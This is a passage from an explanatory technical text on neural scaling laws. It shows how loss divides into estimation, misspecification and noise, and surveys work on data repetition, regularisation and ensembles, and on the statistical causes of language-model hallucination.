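For language models, the formula 4/d gives a dimension d of about 12 with Besiroglu's size exponent and about 53 with Kaplan's. The models were trained on different texts, but much of the gap probably arises because one fit includes a floor on the loss and the other omits it. A dimension estimated from a fitted exponent is therefore no more reliable than the way the fit divides the loss among its terms.

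The theory also predicts that an additive law should fail when a model of fixed size receives far more data than it needs. The data term should then shrink as 1/D, not as D^(−0.37). Kaplan's law has this 1/D behavior, and Videau's coupled law moves closer to it. With the SK-Grid constants, the loss in Videau's law falls as D^(−0.2) when data are the main limit, and the remaining data penalty falls as D^(−0.63) when model size is the main limit.

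### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The number of parameters active for any one token is then much smaller than the total. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, bounds the excess squared error of the empirical risk minimiser, up to constants and logarithms, by

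N^(−2s/d) + N/n + T·ℓ·k·ln(eM/k)/n

where N is the number of active parameters, n the number of examples, s the smoothness of the target and d the dimension of the data. The last term is the cost of routing in a network with T layers, sequences of length ℓ, and k active experts out of M in each layer. It comes from counting every possible assignment of tokens to experts.

With 32 layers, sequences of 2,048 tokens and 2 active experts out of 64, the numerator of the routing term is about 590,000. If the model has a billion active parameters, this is less than a thousandth of the numerator of the estimation term, ignoring constants. The bound therefore suggests that a mixture-of-experts model should scale like an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters. Under certain conditions, adding experts can also reduce the misspecification error.

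With p = 2s/d, balancing the first two terms makes the number of examples grow as N^(1+p), so the best N grows as C^(1/(2+p)). If p = 0.35, parameters should grow as C^0.43 and data as C^0.57, fairly close to the rates measured for ordinary models. Havrilla and Liao (2024) tested a theory of this type for ordinary transformers on language-modelling benchmarks. Zoubeirou a Mayaki presents the mixture-of-experts bound as a cautious worst-case baseline and expects real routers to use far fewer assignments than it allows.

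### Solvable linear models

In linear regression, the size term and the data term can both be calculated within one model. Lin and others analysed this case in 2024, in the limit where model size and dataset size grow together. A simple version shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the target is a sum of many independent features with similar coefficients, and the variance of the i-th feature is i^(−(1+r)) for some r above zero. A learner that uses only the first N features misses the combined variance of the rest, which is about N^(−r)/r, so the power law in the variances produces a power law in the misspecification error.

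Bahri and colleagues show that when a learner has all the features and D noiseless examples, its loss after full training falls as D^(−r), with the same exponent as the size term. They confirm that the exponents match using random features of handwritten digits.

Stopping after one pass changes the data exponent. Each gradient step reduces the error along a feature in proportion to its variance, so D steps of constant size are enough only for features with a variance above roughly 1/D. These are the first D^(1/(1+r)) features, and the error that remains is proportional to

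D^(−r/(1+r))

With r = 0.35, the loss falls as D^(−0.35) after full training but only as D^(−0.26) after a single pass, so optimisation error becomes the larger part of the data term as D grows. Hoffmann's β of 0.28 is closer to the single-pass value, while Besiroglu's 0.37 is closer to the full-training value. Language models are not linear regressions, so the comparison proves little about them, but it suggests that even a precise theory would be hard to test with exponents this uncertain.

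### Predicting exponents from the statistics of language

Two theories from 2026 start from measurable properties of text, and each isolates one of the errors. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies misspecification error in a model that predicts each token from the one before it. The model represents every token by a fixed random vector. If the vector length is less than the vocabulary size, the model cannot store a separate prediction for every token. In natural language, a word's frequency is approximately a power of its frequency rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. From this, Enoch and Dohmatob derive the excess loss as a function of the vector length, the vocabulary size and the Zipf exponent. In some regimes, the excess loss is a power law in the vector length. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on the English text datasets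 WikiText2 and OpenWebText. Limited capacity alone can therefore produce a scaling law, at least in a model that uses only one token of context.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, study the opposite case, in which the model is large enough and only the data are limited. Their theory uses two measurements. The first is how much the next token's entropy falls as the context grows. With n tokens of context, the entropy exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they model as n^(−c).

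A correlation measured on D tokens has a sampling error of about D^(−1/2). The model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance is larger than this error, so the longest useful context grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns everything within that context, its remaining excess loss comes from the context it cannot yet use:

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2c))

If c were 1, a hundred times as much data would make the useful context ten times as long. The excess loss would fall by slightly more than half with γ = 0.325, the value Cagnetta and colleagues measured on a collection of simple children's stories. On Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265.

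Cagnetta and colleagues trained two types of transformer on both datasets and found that the loss fell at close to the predicted rate, especially with long contexts. The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by γ and c. This is a stronger test than matching a single slope, and the curves did roughly coincide. No one can estimate the entropy for long contexts by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues inferred γ from the losses of trained transformers. The prediction is therefore not fully independent of the models it describes, although different architectures gave consistent values of γ. The assumption of fast learning within the useful context may also fail for other learners, and they expect it to fail for shallow networks.

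It is still unclear whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions the popular explanation that scaling laws come from such power laws, and uses random walks on graphs as a simplified model of language. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments of this kind in which the loss followed a power law even though the data had no explicit power-law structure.

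## Telling which error dominates and reducing it

An analyst whose model performs poorly has to decide whether to collect more data or train a larger model. The better choice depends on which error is larger, but the analyst can't measure either error directly because the Bayes predictor and the best-in-class predictor are both unknown. Analysts usually infer the errors from how the loss changes with the amount of data and the size of the model.

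### Extrapolating a learning curve

In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues proposed training a model on samples of increasing size and fitting its test loss with

L(n) = a + b/n^c

If estimation error vanishes as the sample grows, the plateau a is the Bayes risk plus the misspecification error, and b/n^c is the estimation error. They also fitted the training loss, which rises towards the same plateau from below.

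In the bin example, the average training loss is as far below the plateau as the average test loss is above it. With nine bins and 90 examples, the expected training loss is 0.226 and the expected test loss is 0.276. The plateau is their midpoint, 0.251, and the estimation error is half the gap, 0.025. Analysts therefore take a wide gap between training and test loss as a sign of estimation error, and a high loss on both as a sign of misspecification or noise.

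This rule fails for models that can fit their training data exactly. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90 per cent. If the test labels are random too, the network's estimation error is almost zero, even though the gap between its training and test errors suggests a huge one. No predictor can guess random labels in ten categories with an error below 90 per cent.

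Extrapolation has the same weakness as fitted scaling laws, because curves with quite different plateaus can fit the same measurements about equally well.

### Why a plateau cannot separate noise from misspecification

Even a perfectly measured plateau gives only the sum of the Bayes risk and the misspecification error. Suppose a learner with two bins faces one of two data sources. In the first, the target is x and the noise has variance 0.25, as before. In the second, the target is 0.25 on the left half of the interval and 0.75 on the right half, and the noise has variance 0.2708. The learner's expected training and test losses are the same for both sources at every sample size, but its misspecification error is 0.0208 on the first source and zero on the second.

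Fitting a larger model can distinguish these two sources. With 20 bins, the plateau falls to 0.2502 on the first source and stays at 0.2708 on the second. However, an unchanged plateau does not prove that the remaining error is noise, because the larger model may have the same limitation as the smaller one. Suppose Y is the product of two independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A model that adds a function of the first input to a function of the second can do no better than predict zero, however flexible the functions are. That prediction always has a squared error of 1, although the data contain no noise.

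Repeated measurements avoid this problem. Given two independent outputs at the same input, half their average squared difference is the noise variance, regardless of the model. This is practical in a laboratory but rarely for language data, where a long passage seldom occurs twice with independent continuations.

### Varying size and data separately

Another procedure is to train models of several sizes on the same data, then train one model on several amounts of data. If a larger model lowers the test loss, the fall in misspecification error outweighs any rise in estimation error. If more data lowers the test loss, estimation error made up part of the loss with less data.

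These results show which change helps next, but not which error is larger. At the best size, making the model slightly larger or smaller doesn't improve it, but the two errors can still differ. The estimation error there was twice the misspecification error in the bin example, and a tenth of it with 20 inputs and a target of bounded slope.

The procedure is easier to interpret when the noise is negligible. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how often particles interact in a given way. A formula generates the training data, so the only noise is numerical and usually tiny. They varied the number of parameters, the number of examples and the amount of computation one at a time. With so little noise, if the error stops falling as one of these increases, one of the other two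 is too small.

With noisy data, researchers can make the model so large that its size no longer affects its error, then extrapolate that error to unlimited data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) does this for networks that classify sprays of particles. The level at which the error flattens out estimates the Bayes risk, provided that larger models of that type can approach the Bayes predictor and training finds the right weights.

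### Experiments with a known truth

Researchers can check such inferences on data they generate themselves. In teacher–student experiments like those of Zhu and colleagues, they know the Bayes risk because they choose the noise. If the student has the teacher's design and is at least as wide, it has no misspecification error, so all its excess risk is estimation and optimisation error. If a narrower student is trained on a practically unlimited supply of fresh examples, its excess risk is misspecification and optimisation error.

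Random teachers produce data that do not resemble photographs. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a more realistic test from normalising flows. A normalising flow is a network that turns random noise into an image by reversible steps, so it gives an exact probability density for any image. The researchers trained one flow for each class of image, froze the flows and used them to generate new labelled images. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each class for each image, which is the Bayes predictor for the generated data.

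On animal faces in three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals), the Bayes risk is 0.012 nats and the best possible classifier misclassifies 0.23 per cent of images. On a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, the figures are 0.10 nats and 4.0 per cent. The table shows the excess risk in nats on the animal faces for two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-18 and the image transformer ViT-B-16.

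| Classifier | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that excess risk keeps shrinking after the total loss appears flat, because noise then makes up most of the loss. The results on animal faces do not fit that explanation well. With 40,000 images, the ResNet's excess risk is still more than twice the Bayes risk, so about two thirds of its loss is avoidable.

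Knowing the exact Bayes risk is not enough to divide the excess risk into its parts. The transformer's excess risk was the same at 10,000 and 40,000 images, which Khorasani and colleagues attribute to the lack of pretraining on other images. Pretraining changes the initial weights but not the hypothesis class, so if they are right, the class contains better predictors that training did not find. An analyst who saw only the unchanged excess risk might mistake it for misspecification error. On ImageNet, progress stalled between about 2,000 and 10,000 images and then resumed, so an analyst who stopped at 10,000 would have taken a temporary stall for a lasting plateau.

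The fitted rates are less convincing than the measured errors. ResNet-18's excess risk fell by 79 per cent between 100 and 10,000 images. The exponent fitted to ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same type, implies a fall of only 16 per cent over that range. The exact Bayes risk also applies only to the generated images, which are smoother than real photographs.

### What reduces each error

A larger or better-designed model reduces misspecification error. More examples, or more informative ones, reduce estimation error. When Khorasani and colleagues replaced each class label with the exact class probabilities, accuracy rose at four of five sample sizes, by up to about one percentage point. On ImageNet, they also selected images to label where the classifier's excess risk was highest. Accuracy improved 1.6 times as much as when they selected the images with the least certain predictions,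 many of which were ambiguous. Both methods need the exact probabilities, which are not available for real data.

For language models, new examples may become scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while pretraining computation grows fourfold. Developers could then run short of new text while they still have computation to spare.

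### Repeating the data

The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained once on 178 billion tokens with one trained four times on 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. They replaced the data term's D with an effective number of tokens,

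D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

In this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

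P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Like the classical benchmark d/(2n), the penalty grows with parameters per example. In their most detailed version, each further repetition does more harm than the last.

Muennighoff and colleagues used their law to recommend spending extra computation mainly on more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues use theirs to recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations on a dataset of 500 million tokens with the same computation budget. The model chosen by their own law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a loss of 2.88 nats per token after three passes. The model chosen by Muennighoff and colleagues' law had 950 million parameters and reached 2.96 after seven passes.

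The useful number of repetitions may also depend on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression that this number grows with the number of examples, so a constant R* cannot be right in general. Altering the examples between passes can also help. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that networks for predicting forces on atoms overfitted when trained for 100 passes on 1 per cent of the data. With altered copies of the examples, the loss followed the same power law as in training on fresh data.

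### Stronger regularisation

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data. When they also tuned the weight decay, the loss fell steadily with model size, and the best weight decay for the largest models was over 30 times the usual value. An analyst who varies model size at fixed data without tuning the regularisation well could therefore wrongly conclude that the larger model has too much capacity for the data.

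| Training method, 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size tried | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The first figure was measured, and the others are extrapolated. The usual method would need 2.29 times as much data to match the loss of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to match 3.17. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the loss that the usual method would reach with 3.75 times as much data.

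In these results, the error from limited data dominates. A single model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57, only 0.14 above the limit for unlimited size. Kim and colleagues' fits across larger datasets put the loss with unlimited data at about 1.9. At 200 million tokens, the shortage of data therefore adds about 1.5 nats, roughly ten times as much as the shortage of parameters. The 1.9 figure is extrapolated from earlier extrapolations, but the shortage of data would still dominate even if that figure were substantially wrong.

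Strong regularisation can also change how different types of model compare. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, reached a loss of 3.60, while an ordinary next-token model reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor regularisation of the next-token model.

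Xu and colleagues then trained next-token models on both the original text and copies with random tokens masked. This lowered the loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the largest, as expected if larger models have more estimation error to remove. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. In their experiments, a shortage of data also raised the loss more for larger models, contrary to the additive scaling law.

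### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues trained the members on the same text but with different initial weights and orders of examples. Part of each member's error depends on these random choices, and averaging K members divides that part by about K. The gap between the ensemble's loss and the limit it approaches as K grows shrank at close to this rate. Averaging cannot remove the errors that all the members share from learning the same text.

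The best members for a large ensemble were trained for more passes with less weight decay than the best single model. Each overfitted more on its own, but much of the extra error averaged out. One possible explanation, which Kim and colleagues mention from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a single network tends to learn only one of several features of the data that could each support a prediction, whereas different members of an ensemble learn different ones.

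An ensemble can also reduce misspecification error, because the average of its members need not belong to their class. For example, averaging K networks that each have one hidden layer of n units gives a single network with Kn hidden units. Barron's bound on the misspecification error is therefore K times smaller for the best possible ensemble than for the best single member. An ensemble whose members are trained independently may not achieve this gain, since they may all make the same approximation. An ensemble of linear models never achieves it, because their average is also linear. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, even an unlimited ensemble of 150-million-parameter models did worse than the estimated limit for a single large model.

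Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model can be trained on its output. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. The resulting model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to divide a limited amount of computation between model size, passes over the data and ensemble members. With 100 million tokens and fixed weight decay, the lowest loss was 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations, and more computation raised the loss. Adjusting the weight decay and learning rate to each model's size and number of passes lowered it to 3.27 with the same amount of computation. With ten times as much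 computation, their method used an ensemble and reached a loss below 3.20. By their rule of thumb, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for a dataset of this size, and this threshold grows almost in proportion to the square of the number of tokens.

All these experiments used small datasets by the standards of commercial models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still about a thousandth of Chinchilla's training data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also warns that reaching the lowest possible loss can take too many consecutive training steps to be practical, even with abundant hardware.

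### An application: false statements by language models

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove lower bounds on how often this happens after pretraining. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, identifies estimation error as one cause and misspecification as another. Both versions assume that the training text contains no false statements. The Bayes predictor would then produce none, so every false statement a model produces results from excess error.

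The proof turns the language model into a classifier of true and false statements. Let V be the number of valid statements and W the number of plausible false ones. Half of the classifier's test cases come from the distribution of the training text, and half are drawn uniformly at random from the W false statements. The classifier labels a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above 1/W.

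The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. When it accepts a false statement, the model must generate that statement with probability above 1/W. When it rejects true statements, the model gives them a total probability of at most V/W. If the model is calibrated, it gives all the rejected statements together the same probability as the training distribution does, so the rest of that probability must go to false statements. Adding the two cases gives

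rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − V/W − δ

where δ measures the model's miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the log loss.

Birthdays illustrate estimation error. They follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a new question will concern a missing fact. They calculate the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If this fraction is 20 per cent, a calibrated model should state false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time. Small corrections in the theorem lower this bound to about 18 per cent with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration. They also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the bound.

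For misspecification, they replace the classification error in the bound with the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in each. If it chooses "her mind" with probability q, it errs with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second, so its average error is ½ for every q, however much text it is trained on. A word-counting model that uses more of the preceding words can learn to match the pronoun to the subject, but the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of words it uses.

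Letter counting may be a modern example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues take DeepSeek-V3's failure as evidence of a poor model, assuming the two models had similar training data.

The main objections concern the assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a similar bound for rare facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this bound is uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. The corrections in the newer theorem shrink as the corpus grows, but the theorem assumes that each correct answer is an independent random draw. Many real facts are partly predictable from others, so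 a model could make fewer errors than the bound implies.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the earlier result also requires calibration. The newer bounds do too, and a model need not stay calibrated after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no false statements, so they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models without further training. They argue that hallucinations persist because benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.
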